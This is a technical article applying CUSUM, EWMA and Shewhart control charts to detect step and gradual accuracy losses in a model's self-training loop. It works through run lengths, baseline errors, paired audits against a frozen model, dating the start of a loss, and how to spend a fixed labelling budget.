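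Lucas and Saccucci calculated the worst case, in which the EWMA is near its upper limit when the loss begins. For the EWMA matched to the CUSUM, the mean delay in detecting a loss of one standard error rose from 10.1 rounds to 13.3, and for a loss of three standard errors it rose from 2.6 to 4.2. They thought this case highly unlikely, but it is more likely in a self-training loop, because the loop is meant to raise accuracy.

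They recommend adding a Shewhart limit to the EWMA, 4 to 4.5 standard errors from the baseline, so that a very bad audit triggers an alarm whatever the average is. In the example, this limit is 22 to 24 errors, which would catch a collapse but hardly ever a 3-point loss. A developer interested only in losses can instead reset the average to the baseline whenever it would rise above it, so that good audits no longer offset later losses. This version has a different ARL, so it needs its own limit.

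Another modification, the head start, helps detect losses that are present when the chart begins. The CUSUM starts at half its limit, which is 7.5 points here, instead of zero. For a two-sided chart, SigmaXL, a maker of statistics software, calculates that this cuts the delay in detecting a loss of one standard error from 10.4 rounds to 6.4 and reduces the ARL only from 465 to 430. However, early false alarms become much more common. A chart with a head start either gives an alarm fairly soon or falls to zero and continues as an ordinary CUSUM. For the ARL to drop by 35 rounds, about 8% of runs with no loss must end in an early alarm, or about 4% on one side.

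### Moving the limit

Lowering the limit shortens the delay by a few rounds but increases false alarms by a large factor. For a shift of one standard error, Lucas and Saccucci give mean delays for the best EWMA of 7.0 rounds at an ARL of 100, 10.2 at 500, 13.2 at 2,000 and 15.2 at 5,000. Above an ARL of 500, each doubling of the ARL adds about 1.5 rounds, which fits the logarithm in Lorden's formula.

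The next table applies this to the CUSUM in accuracy points. The last two columns give the probability of a false alarm during the 12 planned rounds and the probability of an alarm in those rounds if the step loss starts in round 1. The last row is the Shewhart chart from the first section.

| Limit | Mean rounds to a false alarm | Mean delay for the step loss | False alarm within 12 rounds | Loss found within 12 rounds |
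|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 points | 100 | 6 | 9% | 90% |
| 12 points | 280 | 8 | 3% | 80% |
| 15 points | 700 | 10 | 1% | 70% |
| 18 points | 1,800 | 12 | 0.3% | 60% |
| Shewhart, 20 errors | 505 | 31 | 2.4% | 32% |

The CUSUM with a limit of 12 has nearly the same false-alarm probability as the Shewhart chart and is about two and a half times as likely to detect the loss. The textbook limit of 15 seems too high for this loop unless avoiding false alarms is very important, because it lowers the false-alarm probability only from 3% to 1% and misses three in ten losses.

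These are the best conditions for detection because the loss starts in the first round. If it starts in round 7, only six audits can show it, and the chart with a limit of 15 detects it about 30% of the time.

### Twelve rounds and the false-alarm probability

The average run length (ARL) suits a factory chart that runs for years and restarts after every alarm. *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (Polunchenko and Tartakovsky, 2011) distinguishes this repeated use from a single run, in which nothing after the first alarm matters. A 12-round self-training loop is a single run, so its developer wants to know the chance of a false alarm before the loop ends, which the ARL gives only indirectly.

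The ARL is also a poor guide to a typical run, because run lengths vary widely when no loss is present. For a Shewhart chart with an ARL of 370, SigmaXL found a median run length of 255 by simulation. *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* gives the best argument for using the ARL anyway. For a broad class of charts, the time to a false alarm approaches an exponential distribution as the control limit rises, and the mean fully determines an exponential distribution.

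The approximation is worst at short run lengths, such as the 12 rounds here. Lucas and Saccucci found the same for the EWMA, whose run lengths were close to geometric (the counterpart of exponential for whole rounds) except when short. For the CUSUM with a limit of 15 and an ARL of 700, a geometric distribution would put the risk of a false alarm over 12 rounds at 1.7%. The calculated risk is about 1%, because a total that starts at zero needs several rounds to reach the limit. A head start raises the risk in early rounds.

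A chart can have a high ARL and still have a substantial chance of an early false alarm. For example, a rule that gives a false alarm in round 1 with probability 10% and otherwise in round 555 has an ARL of about 500, yet it would stop one healthy 12-round loop in ten. In *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, Ramdas (2026) proves that a large class of charts, including the likelihood-ratio CUSUM and the Shiryaev–Roberts rule, cannot do this. If the theory guarantees that a chart in this class has an ARL of at least b, the probability of a false alarm within t rounds is at most t/b.

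For the limit of 15 points, b is about 100, so the bound over 12 rounds is 12%, far above the calculated 1%. Guaranteeing a false alarm probability of at most 5% would require b = 240, which means a limit of about 18 points and, from the table, two more rounds of delay. But the bound also covers loops whose length isn't fixed beforehand. If a developer decides from the results whether to continue, the probability of a false alarm before the end is at most the mean number of rounds divided by b.

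In 1998, Lai suggested replacing the ARL with a limit on the probability of a false alarm in every window of m consecutive observations, according to *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025). *An Accurate Method for Determining the Pre-Change Run-Length Distribution* (2013) reports that he found this condition stricter than a lower bound on the ARL when m is suitable. In the example, m would be 12.

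### Mei's criticism of the ARL

Yajun Mei argued in 2008 that the ARL can be misleading even as a summary of long-run behaviour. His example was a process whose baseline is drawn at random from a mixture of distributions. A chart for such a process can have finite detection delays but an infinite ARL, because the average includes rare cases in which the chart almost never gives a false alarm.

A milder version could easily occur in the running example. Suppose a developer sets the chart for 90%, but half of all loops start at 91% and half at 89%. With a limit of 15, the ARL is about 16,000 rounds for the first group and 75 for the second. The average is about 8,000, which suggests that false alarms are very rare, but a loop in the second group has about an 8% risk of one within 12 rounds. Mei proposed the expected false-alarm rate, which averages the false-alarm rates instead of the run lengths.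 Here it is about one in 150 rounds, which is much closer to what the developer would see.

The journal *Sequential Analysis* published the paper with comments from eight experts, and Mei replied in *Author's Responses* (2008). Several commentators agreed that the ARL was not enough, but they disagreed mainly about what should replace it. One group proposed limits on the probability of a false alarm over short stretches, arguing that detection is itself local. Chan and Lai preferred a Bayesian treatment of the unknown baseline, and they also discussed how to compute the ARL and better ways of evaluating rules in complex systems. The exponential approximation answers most of the criticism when the baseline is known and the run is long, but a short self-training loop usually meets neither condition.

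### A baseline from too few labels

Published run lengths assume that the user knows the true mean and spread, which SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* calls unlikely in practice. Setting the baseline only a point or two too high greatly shortens the ARL, as it does for the likelihood version of the CUSUM. If the model's true starting accuracy is 88% but the developer believes it is 90%, the chart with a limit of 15 has about a one-in-three chance of a false alarm within 12 rounds.

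If the developer takes the baseline from one audit of 100 labels, there is about a one in five chance that the audit will measure 93% or better when the true accuracy is 90%. A healthy model then appears to have lost 3 points, and the chart has about a 70% chance of giving a false alarm within the loop. There is also about a one in five chance that the audit will measure 87% or worse, in which case the chart will almost certainly miss a true fall to 87%. The chart is therefore close to useless in about two loops in five, whatever its limit.

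Using 400 labels for the baseline halves its standard error to 1.5 points and leaves about 67 labels for each round. An error of that size still uses up the whole allowance. A large existing set of reliably labelled questions would be better, if it has the same mix as the audits and the model hasn't trained on it. Without one, the developer can design the chart around the accuracy that would be unacceptable, as Mei did in 2006, and accept that the false alarm rate will depend on the model's starting accuracy.

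### Variation that extra labels do not remove

Suppose randomness in training makes the true accuracy of successive models vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, independently from round to round. With audits of 100 labels, the sampling error is 3 points and the total standard deviation is √(9 + 1) = 3.16 points. With 1,000 labels, the sampling error is 0.95 points and the total is 1.38 points, 45% more than the binomial distribution predicts.

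Ignoring the extra variation therefore causes more false alarms with large audits than with small ones. In the normal calculation, a one-sided CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 has an ARL of 930 if sampling error is the only variation. The extra point of variation reduces the ARL to about 590 with 100 labels and about 80 with 1,000. The drop is larger with 1,000 labels because the allowance has shrunk to 0.47 points and the limit to 4.7, while the models still vary by one point.

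Setting the chart for the total standard error of 1.38 points restores the ARL to 930. The 3-point loss is then a little over two standard errors, and the mean delay is between three and four rounds instead of ten. But this takes 12,000 labels over the loop, ten times the budget. More labels would help very little, because the standard error can't go below the 1 point that comes from training.

Lucas and Saccucci describe the same error structure in chemical processes. They argue that if all the variation came from sampling, an ordinary Shewhart chart with larger samples could be used for any size of shift. When part of the variation comes from the process itself, larger samples reduce only the sampling part, so a chart that combines rounds remains useful for small shifts.

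The developer has to estimate the extra variation from the audits. David Laney's p′-chart, published in 2002, is a common way to do this for proportions. It divides each audit's deviation from the baseline by its binomial standard error, then estimates the standard deviation of these scores from the differences between consecutive ones. It multiplies the width of the limits by that standard deviation, which would be about 1.45 for the 1,000-label audits above. A single step or a slow decline changes the differences very little, but would inflate a standard deviation taken over the whole loop. Twelve audits give only eleven differences, though, and an estimate from so few can easily be wrong by a fifth or more. Records of earlier loops with the same model and training method would give a better estimate.

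## Calculations for losses that grow round by round

A step loss comes from a cause that acts once, such as a bug in the rule that picks the training answers. Self-training can also lose accuracy in every round, because each model can learn some of the previous model's labelling errors before it labels the next batch. This loss keeps growing until somebody stops the loop. Engineers have the same problem with tool wear, which is why *Adaptive EWMA procedures for monitoring processes subject to linear drifts* studies slow drifts as well as sudden shifts.

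The theory for a step loss fits this case imperfectly because it assumes that every audit after the loss adds the same evidence on average. When the loss grows each round, the first few audits add almost nothing and the later ones add a lot. The CUSUM's allowance is also harder to choose, because it should be half the loss, and here the loss grows from 1 point in the first round to 7 points in the seventh.

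### The cube-root result

Suppose accuracy falls by d in every round, from a baseline p, and each audit has n labels. In the i-th round of the loss, accuracy is i × d below the baseline. Since an audit's mean evidence is about half the squared loss in standard errors, the i-th audit adds n i² d²/(2p(1 − p)), and the total after m rounds is

n d² (1² + 2² + … + m²) / (2p(1 − p)).

A chart collects this much evidence only if it is designed for the true slope. Such a chart weights each audit by the number of rounds since the loss began, so the sixth audit counts six times as much as the first.

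The sum of squares is close to m³/3 when m is large. Setting the total equal to an alarm limit h and solving for m gives a delay of about

m = (6 h p(1 − p) / (n d²))^(1/3).

The delay therefore falls only with the cube root of the number of labels. Cao, Xie and Gebraeel (2015), in *Multi-Sensor Slope Change Detection*, obtained the same formula for a bank of sensors whose readings start to drift. They proved that, to a first approximation, no rule can have a shorter delay as the required ARL grows. In their simulations with 10 of 100 sensors drifting and an ARL of 5,000, drifting nine times as fast cut the mean delay from 54.15 to 12.74 observations, a factor of 4.25, close to the 4.33 the formula gives.

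### The running example

In the example, n d² is 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01 and 2p(1 − p) is 0.18, so the evidence is the sum of squares divided by 18. The table gives the mean evidence for a loss of 1 point a round starting in round 1. It also gives the paths that the CUSUM, in accuracy points, and the EWMA, with λ = 0.2, would follow if every audit measured the true accuracy exactly.

| Round | True accuracy | Evidence, slope known | CUSUM (limit 15) | EWMA (limit 87.04%) |
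|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 0.06 | 0 | 89.80% |
| 2 | 88% | 0.28 | 0.5 | 89.44% |
| 3 | 87% | 0.78 | 2 | 88.95% |
| 4 | 86% | 1.67 | 4.5 | 88.36% |
| 5 | 85% | 3.06 | 8 | 87.69% |
| 6 | 84% | 5.06 | 12.5 | 86.95% |
| 7 | 83% | 7.78 | 18 | 86.16% |

With the slope known, the evidence reaches 5 after six rounds. The exact binomial values are slightly lower, 4.5 after six rounds and 6.8 after seven, because answers vary more as accuracy falls. Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021), in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, prove that the guaranteed ARL of e^h still holds when the distribution keeps shifting after the change, so a limit of 5 gives a guarantee similar to that of the CUSUM's limit of 15 points.

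The EWMA barely crosses its limit in round 6, when accuracy is 84%, and the CUSUM gives its alarm in round 7, at 83%. The CUSUM is not designed for losses that grow, but this makes it only slightly less effective, because one bad round near the end adds as much to its sum as several near the beginning.

Sampling error can make the alarm earlier or later. The CUSUM's mean delay is about six and a half rounds, slightly less than on the noiseless path, because the total can't go below zero, so lucky audits lower it less than unlucky ones raise it. A Shewhart chart with its limit at 20 errors has a mean delay of 7.4 rounds, compared with 31 for the step loss. A loss that grows by a point a round soon becomes large enough to show in a single audit, so adding up results across rounds saves only about one round. The starting round matters more, and if the loss begins in round 7, the CUSUM has about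 an even chance of an alarm before the loop ends.

### Doubling the labels or halving the loss

The next table repeats the noiseless calculation for 200 labels per audit and for a loss of half a point per round. With 200 labels, the CUSUM's limit can drop from 15 points to 7.5 with little change in its ARL, and the EWMA's limit rises to 87.9%.

| Case | Slope known | CUSUM | EWMA | Accuracy at the CUSUM's alarm |
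|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 labels, 1 point a round | 6 | 7 | 6 | 83% |
| 200 labels, 1 point a round | 5 | 5 | 5 | 85% |
| 100 labels, half a point a round | 10 | 11 | 10 | 84.5% |

Doubling the labels to 200 per round would use 2,400 over the loop, twice the budget, and the chart would detect a gradual loss one or two rounds sooner. The same increase would halve the detection delay for a step loss, but halving the delay for a gradual loss of known slope takes eight times the labels, or 800 per round.

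Halving the rate of loss multiplies the delay by about 1.6, whereas halving a step loss multiplies it by about four. With the CUSUM, the model has lost 5.5 points by the time of the alarm at the slower rate, instead of 7. Slow losses therefore do less damage per loop than their delays suggest, provided the loop lasts long enough for the alarm to come. At half a point a round, the Shewhart chart has only about a 52% chance of an alarm in twelve rounds, so accumulating evidence across rounds does help here.

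A stricter limit also lengthens the detection delay by a smaller percentage for a gradual loss than for a step loss. Raising the required ARL from 500 to 5,000 increases its logarithm by 37%. By the asymptotic formulas, this adds 37% to the delay for a step loss and 11% for a gradual one.

### Published run lengths under drift

Since the early 1990s, statisticians have calculated how long standard charts take to detect a linear drift. *Evaluation of control charts under linear trend* (Aerne, Champ and Rigdon, 1991) is the closest published match to the example, and its figures appear in Knoth's software manual under *Compute ARLs of EWMA control charts under drift*. For a drift of 0.316 standard errors a round, or 0.95 points with 100 labels, a two-sided EWMA with an ARL of 465 gave an alarm after an average of 6.7 rounds with λ = 0.133, 6.4 with λ = 0.25 and 6.5 with λ = 0.5, so the choice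 of weight hardly matters at this rate. For λ = 0.25, interpolating in the same figures gives about 5.0 rounds with twice as many labels and 9.5 with half the loss per round, both close to the cube-root formula's predictions.

*Comparisons of control schemes for monitoring the means of processes* (Zou, Liu and Wang, 2009) compares five kinds of chart under drift. Knoth's *Compute ARLs of CUSUM control charts under drift* reprints its run lengths for one-sided CUSUM and EWMA charts, which appear below, converted to accuracy points for audits of 100 labels. All the charts have an ARL of about 1,730 when there is no loss.

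| Loss per round | CUSUM, allowance 0.75 | CUSUM, allowance 1.5 | CUSUM, allowance 2.25 | EWMA, λ = 0.11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 points | 22.6 | 21.6 | 22.7 | 21.1 |
| 0.3 points | 15.4 | 14.7 | 14.2 | 13.9 |
| 1.5 points | 6.6 | 5.5 | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| 3 points | 4.6 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 3.8 |

Tripling the allowance changes the detection delay by less than one and a half rounds in this range, so a developer who doesn't know the slope can keep a CUSUM designed for a 3-point step loss. Losses of 0.3 points a round or less usually go undetected through a twelve-round loop whichever chart is used, but they lower accuracy by at most 3.6 points in that time.

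Zou and colleagues found that a likelihood-ratio chart built for a linear trend, which estimates the slope from the data, performed best overall when the ARL was very large. At ARLs closer to those in use, a generalised EWMA also gave well-balanced protection against slow and fast drifts. Both are easy to run on twelve audits, but the figures above show that they could improve only slightly on the ordinary charts when accuracy falls by a point a round.

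The published figures mostly assume that the drift starts with the first audit. Knoth also simulated an EWMA with λ = 0.1 and a drift that begins after 50 clean rounds. For a drift of 0.25 standard errors per round, the mean detection delay was 7.6 rounds, compared with 7.8 when the drift started with the first audit.

### Losses that speed up or fade

A loop's loss may not grow in a straight line. Liang and colleagues cover a wider class of losses by defining a growth function, the total expected evidence after m observations. They show that the shortest possible detection delay is roughly the time this function takes to reach the logarithm of the ARL. The cube-root result is the special case where the growth function is proportional to m³.

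If the shift grows exponentially, the delay depends on the logarithm of the logarithm of the ARL, so a developer could ask for far fewer false alarms with almost no added delay. A loss that fades is much harder to detect. In one of the paper's simulations, the shift starts at one standard deviation and shrinks in proportion to i^(−0.2). At that rate, a 3-point loss in the first round of the example would shrink to 1.8 points by the twelfth. The twelve audits would provide total evidence of about 3.2, compared with 6 for a loss that stayed at 3 points. If a shift fades as fast as 1/√i, the evidence grows only logarithmically and the theory no longer guarantees detection. A temporary loss that small may not be worth an alarm unless the model's outputs from the bad rounds remain in the training data.

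These rules have no simple recursion like Page's. Liang and colleagues give the example of three observations, 1, 0 and 10. After the first two, the most likely start of an exponentially growing shift is the second observation, but when the third arrives, it moves back to the first. The chart therefore has to keep the earlier audits and recalculate, as the generalised likelihood-ratio rule does.

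The exact shape need not be known in advance. Liang and colleagues applied a version that estimates the shape from the data to daily COVID-19 cases in three parts of the United States, starting on 15 June 2021. It crossed its limit around late July in all three, at the start of a new wave. Xie and colleagues describe a dynamic CUSUM for losses that pass through distinct phases, such as a decline followed by a plateau. It maximises over the unknown length of each phase and still has a recursive update.

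### What to put on the chart

When accuracy falls by 1 point every round, the loss is easier to detect by comparing each audit with a fixed baseline than with the previous audit. The difference between two audits has a standard error of 4.2 points, against 3 for one audit. By round 7 the shortfall from the baseline is 7 points, or 2.3 standard errors, while the change since round 6 is still only 1 point, or 0.24 standard errors.

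Adding up the round-to-round changes does not fix this, because the sum from round 1 to round 7 is just the seventh audit minus the first, and the five audits between them cancel out. The result is a fall of 6 points with a standard error of 4.2, or 1.4 standard errors. The shortfalls from a known baseline over the same seven rounds add up to 28 points with a standard error of 7.9, or 3.5 standard errors. A step loss is even harder to detect from the changes, because it appears in only one of them, at 0.7 standard errors.

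Cao and colleagues warn that differencing doubles the variance. In their simulated readings from an aircraft engine, the upward trend in one sensor was plain in the original signal but almost invisible after differencing. A CUSUM on the differences either rose slowly or failed to show the change.

#### Pairing with a frozen model

A third option is to freeze an early model, test it on the same fresh questions as the current model in every audit, and chart the difference in accuracy. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, contribute nothing to the difference. If b is the share of questions that only the frozen model gets right and c the share that only the current model gets right, the difference has mean c − b and variance (b + c − (b − c)²)/n.

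With no loss, b equals c and the variance is (b + c)/n. An audit against a known 90% baseline has variance 0.09/n, so pairing is more precise only if exactly one of the two models is right on fewer than 9% of questions. At 4%, the standard error with 100 questions is 2 points instead of 3. This share will tend to rise as training moves the current model further from the frozen one, so the advantage shrinks in the later rounds, when the loss is largest.

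Pairing compares much better when the baseline is uncertain, as it usually is. An error in an estimated baseline shifts every round of the chart in the same direction, whereas a paired audit measures its own baseline each time, so the errors are independent and average out. Pairing also largely cancels changes in question difficulty, because a harder batch lowers both models' scores and barely changes the difference. However, a paired chart cannot show whether accuracy is good enough for users, so a developer would still want to measure accuracy itself occasionally.

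Comparing two models on the same questions need not take twice the labels, because only the questions where their answers differ have to be checked. Where the answers match, the difference in score is zero whether or not they are right. Suppose the final answers are short enough for a program to compare and differ on one question in ten. Then 500 questions produce about 50 disagreements, which take 100 labels to settle, the same number as before. If exactly one model is right on 4% of the questions, the standard error of the difference is √(0.04/500), or 0.9 points. The 3-point step loss would be more than three standard errors in a single audit.

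This is the largest gain from any change to the charts so far, but it requires cheap fresh questions and answers that a machine can compare. Mathematics and multiple choice suit this, but essays do not. If the answers differ on half of the questions, 100 labels cover only 100 questions and there is no gain.

#### A baseline that is supposed to rise

Suppose self-training raises accuracy to 93% by round 4, and accuracy then falls by one point per round. Against a baseline of 90%, the CUSUM stays at zero through round 8 and reaches only 8 points by the end of round 12, when accuracy is 85%, 8 points below its peak. Pairing with the model from before round 1 has the same flaw, because that model's accuracy is also 90%.

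One remedy is to subtract the expected improvement. For data that already have a trend, Cao and colleagues suggest fitting a line to historical data, subtracting it, and charting what remains. This works for a developer with records of many similar loops. A line fitted to the first six audits of the current loop would be useless, because its prediction for round 12 has a standard error of about 6 points.

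Replacing the frozen model is more practical. When the audits show a clear gain, the developer freezes the improved model as the new reference and restarts the CUSUM at zero. If the model from round 4 becomes the reference in the example, the CUSUM crosses 15 points in round 11, the seventh round of the loss. A model may look best partly because of luck in its audits. This matters little with pairing, because the luck doesn't carry over when the reference answers fresh questions in each later audit.

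However, the reference shouldn't move in every round. Each model would then be compared only with the previous one, and the signal would stay at 1 point. Pairing would make that comparison more precise than two separate audits, but a gradual loss would never accumulate on the chart.

### Estimating when the loss began

After an alarm, the developer has to decide which earlier model to return to. The CUSUM gives an estimate of when the loss began with no extra calculation, which is the round after the total was last at zero. The running sum of scores, without resets to zero, is lowest at that last zero. *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) uses this estimate within the chart to choose which observations to include when estimating the size of the change. In the twelve invented audits, the total was last at zero after round 6, so the estimate is round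 7, which is correct.

The estimated start of a gradual loss tends to be late, because the total keeps returning to zero until the shortfall exceeds the allowance of 1.5 points. Without sampling error, a loss of 1 point a round leaves the total last at zero after round 1, so the estimated start is round 2 instead of round 1. At half a point a round, the total is last at zero after round 3, and the estimate is three rounds late. Sampling error can delay the estimate further, because an audit that happens to score high early in the loss resets the total to zero. The model from the round of the last zero has therefore probably already lost some accuracy, typically up to about 1.5 points.

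Other methods for dating a change have the same problem if they assume the wrong shape. Fitting a step loss of unknown size to the seven noiseless audits gives an estimated loss of 5 points starting in round 3. *Detecting A Single Change-point* (2022) shows that even fitting a change of slope can mislead. In its example, changes occur at times 400 and 600, but a fit that allows for only one change places it at 500. In simulations by Cao and colleagues, a chart for sudden shifts detected a drift almost as fast as the chart built for drifts, but its estimate of the starting time had a much larger mean squared error.

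A chart for sudden shifts can therefore give the alarm, and the developer can fit a line afterwards to date the start of the loss. For each possible starting round, the developer finds the slope that best fits the audits since then, and keeps the round with the best fit. *Detection and Estimation of Local Signals* (2020) applies a method for changes of slope to daily case counts from the first phase of the COVID-19 pandemic. The method gave an alarm on 26 February and put the start about five days earlier.

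Seven audits of 100 labels are too few to determine precisely when a loss began, even if the fitted loss has the right shape. On the noiseless path to 83%, the best fit is a loss of 1 point a round starting in round 1. A loss of about 1.5 points a round starting in round 3 has a likelihood only 1.6 times smaller. The likelihood is 3 times smaller for a start in round 4 and about 8 times smaller for a start in round 5. Any start from round 1 to round 4 is therefore plausible.

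*Detecting Gradual Changes in Locally Stationary Processes* (2014) instead estimates the start of a change from the time up to which a test detects no change. This works with long records, but in a short loop the test would miss the first few points of the loss, so the estimate would again be late.

Going back too far when choosing a checkpoint wastes the computing time of a few good rounds. Not going back far enough is worse, because it restarts the loop from a model that has already lost accuracy, and that model labels the next batch. So after an alarm in round 7, with the last zero after round 1 or 2, the developer should return to the model from before round 1. In a longer loop, a reasonable rule is to divide the allowance by the estimated slope and go back that many rounds past the last zero, which is three rounds for a loss of half a point a round. The developer should then compare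 that checkpoint with the frozen reference on fresh questions before training resumes, and must also remove from the training data any answers that later models generated. If the loop's own design caused the loss, it will start again from the restored model, and the chart should restart from zero with that model.

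## Spending a fixed labeling budget: every round, every few rounds, or on a trigger

The calculations so far use 100 labels in every round. The same 1,200 labels would also cover four audits of 300, in rounds 3, 6, 9 and 12. Each periodic audit has a standard error of 1.7 points instead of 3, but a loss can run for two rounds before the next audit. A developer can also hold labels back and use them when an earlier result looks bad.

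### A gradual loss under each schedule

When accuracy falls by 1 point a round and that rate is known, an audit of 300 labels in the i-th round of the loss adds evidence of i²/6, three times as much as an audit of 100. With 100 labels every round, the total evidence reaches the alarm limit of 5 in the sixth round of the loss. With 300 labels every third round, the delay depends on when in the cycle the loss begins.

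| Rounds of the loss with an audit | Total evidence after each | Alarm, limit 5 | Alarm, limit 3.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3rd, 6th | 1.5, 7.5 | round 6 | round 6 |
| 2nd, 5th, 8th | 0.7, 4.8, 15.5 | round 8 | round 5 |
| 1st, 4th, 7th | 0.2, 2.8, 11.0 | round 7 | round 7 |

With the limit at 5, the average delay is seven rounds, one more than with audits in every round. Four audits give fewer chances of a false alarm than twelve, so the periodic chart can have a lower limit. For a limit of h, the guaranteed mean time to a false alarm is e^h audits. Audits are now three rounds apart, so the limit can drop by ln 3, or 1.1, without changing the guarantee in rounds. At 3.9, the average delay is six rounds, the same as with audits in every round.

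The whole improvement comes from one audit, whose total of 4.8 falls between the two limits. Sampling error would make the result less clear, so the schedules are about equally good at detecting a gradual loss.

### A step loss and a collapse

For the 3-point step loss, the periodic CUSUM keeps its allowance of 1.5 points. With a limit of 4 points, its ARL is roughly 650 rounds, close to the 700 of the every-round chart with a limit of 15. Its chance of a false alarm within the loop is also similar, at just over 1%. The next table gives the approximate chance that each chart detects the step loss before the loop ends.

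| Step loss begins in | 100 labels every round | 300 labels every third round |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 70% | 78% |
| Round 7 | 30% | 38% |
| Round 10 | 4% | 10% |

Both charts need an average of about 1,000 labels collected after the loss to give an alarm, which is 3.4 audits for the periodic chart. The periodic chart's mean delay is about eight rounds if an audit falls in the round when the loss begins and about ten if the first audit comes two rounds later. A developer who plans to change the rule for picking training answers can therefore detect a resulting loss about two rounds sooner, on average, by scheduling an audit for the round of the change rather than two rounds later.

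With fewer, larger audits, the chart is more likely to detect the loss by the end of the loop. Using all 1,200 labels in a single audit in round 12 would detect a loss that began in round 1 about 84% of the time, with the same 1% risk of a false alarm. But the developer would learn of the loss only after all twelve rounds of training.

Random variation between models is a reason to audit more often. Suppose again that randomness in training makes the accuracy of successive models vary by 1 point. Twelve audits average out this variation better than four. In the normal calculation, with both charts set for an ARL of 930 rounds, the mean delay in detecting the step loss is 11.2 rounds with an audit every round and 12.0 with an audit every third round. Without the variation, the delays are 10.3 and 9.3 rounds.

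Auditing every round also detects a collapse sooner. If accuracy drops by 20 points, the every-round chart usually gives an alarm in the same round, while the periodic chart can't give one until the next audit, which may be two rounds away. For a 10-point loss, the average delay is about two rounds with either schedule.

### Costs that the label count leaves out

Each audit requires someone to draw the sample, brief the reviewers and settle their disagreements, however few answers they check. Suppose this work uses as much of the budget as 30 labels. It then takes the equivalent of 360 labels over twelve audits, leaving 70 labels per audit, or 120 over four audits, leaving 270 per audit. The mean delay for the step loss rises to about 15 rounds with audits every round, which is longer than the loop, and to between 10 and 11 with audits every third round. The effect on a gradual loss is smaller,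 because that delay depends on the cube root of the number of labels.

A fixed cost of this kind is the usual reason for grouping observations on a CUSUM chart. JMP's *Example of CUSUM Chart with Subgroups* quotes the textbook author Montgomery, who advises using samples larger than one only when there is a significant economy of scale or some other valid reason.

Waiting for an alarm also means training on more wrong answers. Suppose each round adds 10,000 answers to the training data, their accuracy matches the audit's measurement, and accuracy falls by one percentage point per round. The first round then adds 100 extra wrong answers, the second adds 200, and so on, for a total of 2,100 if the alarm comes after six rounds and 3,600 if it comes after eight. The last two rounds add as many extra wrong answers as the first five combined, so the total grows faster than the delay.

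Periodic audits also make it harder to tell when a loss began. If the CUSUM total was last at zero at the audit in round 6 and the alarm comes in round 9, the loss may have begun in round 7, 8 or 9, or slightly earlier. The developer has to go back to the model from round 6 or before, which may mean discarding two good rounds.

### Studies of grouped and single observations

Industrial statisticians have compared these schedules with the number of observations per hour held fixed, which corresponds to a fixed labeling budget. Reynolds and Stoumbos (2004), in *Control Charts and the Efficient Allocation of Sampling Resources*, compared frequent single observations with larger, less frequent samples. They tested Shewhart, EWMA and CUSUM charts on lasting shifts, short-lived shifts and steady drifts, and judged them by expected detection time and a quadratic loss function. Single observations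 with a pair of EWMA or CUSUM charts, one for the mean and one for the spread, performed best overall. Shewhart charts worked best with larger samples, but even then they were worse than these pairs on almost everything except simplicity.

This favours auditing in every round, because a chart that adds up evidence doesn't need each audit to be precise. The finding is an overall result across several kinds of change, so saving labels for a larger audit every few rounds could still have a small advantage in a particular case, such as the 3-point step loss. A factory can sample at any moment, but the model in a self-training loop changes only once a round, so auditing more often than that cannot reveal a change any sooner.

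Reynolds and Stoumbos (2006), in *A New Perspective on the Fundamental Concept of Rational Subgroups*, also compared two ways to take a larger sample. A concentrated sample is taken at one moment at the end of the interval, and a dispersed sample is spread across it. Single observations with EWMA or CUSUM charts again performed best. For Shewhart charts, the better kind of sample depended on how much the user cared about shifts that end before the next sample.

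In the loop, a concentrated audit in round 6 would take all 300 answers from that round, and a dispersed audit would take 100 each from rounds 4, 5 and 6. If accuracy falls by 9 points for a single round and then recovers, the concentrated audit has a one-in-three chance of falling in the bad round. It would then show a shortfall of more than five standard errors, but otherwise it would show nothing. The dispersed audit always includes the bad round, but the average shortfall is only 3 points, or 1.7 standard errors. For a gradual loss, the concentrated audit is better because the latest model has lost the most accuracy. By the sixth round of the loss, its accumulated evidence is 7.5, compared with 5.1 for labels spread over all six rounds.

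A bad round matters even after accuracy recovers if its answers stay in the training data, so it is useful to save some answers from every round. Reviewers can then check three rounds' answers in one session, and the developer can plot each round separately. This keeps the cost of convening reviewers low and dates a loss more precisely, but any alarm has to wait for the session.

### Extra labels after a bad result

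A fixed schedule uses as many labels on a round that looks healthy as on one that looks bad. Reynolds, Amin and colleagues (1988), in *X̄ Charts with Variable Sampling Intervals*, studied a Shewhart chart that takes the next sample sooner if the current one shows some sign of a change. The thesis *Variable sampling interval control charts* develops the same idea for Shewhart and CUSUM charts. It uses a Markov chain to approximate the mean time to an alarm, because the number of samples no longer determines how much time has passed. When both types of chart sample at the same average rate while nothing is wrong, variable-rate charts generally detect small and moderate shifts sooner than fixed-rate charts.

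In a self-training loop, the size of an audit is easier to vary than the interval between audits. Double sampling, a method from the inspection of delivered goods, uses a second sample only if the first is inconclusive. The review *Double sampling monitoring schemes* covers 92 publications on these schemes and reports that they reduce both the sampling effort and the time to detect a change.

Suppose reviewers check 60 answers in every round and another 160 if they find eight or more errors. With no loss, they check the extra 160 in 25% of rounds, for an average of 100 labels per round. After the 3-point step loss, they do so in 53% of rounds, and the average rises to 144. The chart still needs about 1,000 labels to give an alarm, but reviewers produce them in about seven rounds instead of the ten it would take at 100 labels per round.

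A fixed labeling budget complicates this plan because 100 labels is only an average. After covering the first stage in all twelve rounds, the budget has enough labels left for three second stages, but about 35% of loops with no loss would need more. The studies of variable sampling compare charts by their average sampling rate. That suits a factory that runs for years, but a developer's budget can run out in round 9.

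A more flexible version varies the size of each audit with the results so far. The thesis *Control charts applying a sequential test at fixed sampling intervals* develops charts that run Wald's sequential test at each sampling time. It also proposes a version that samples at fixed times and adds samples in between depending on the data. Suppose the developer holds an audit every third round. Reviewers check answers one by one, adding 0.262 for a wrong answer and subtracting 0.034 for a right one. They stop when the total falls to −1 or reaches 4.6, and reaching 4.6 raises an alarm.

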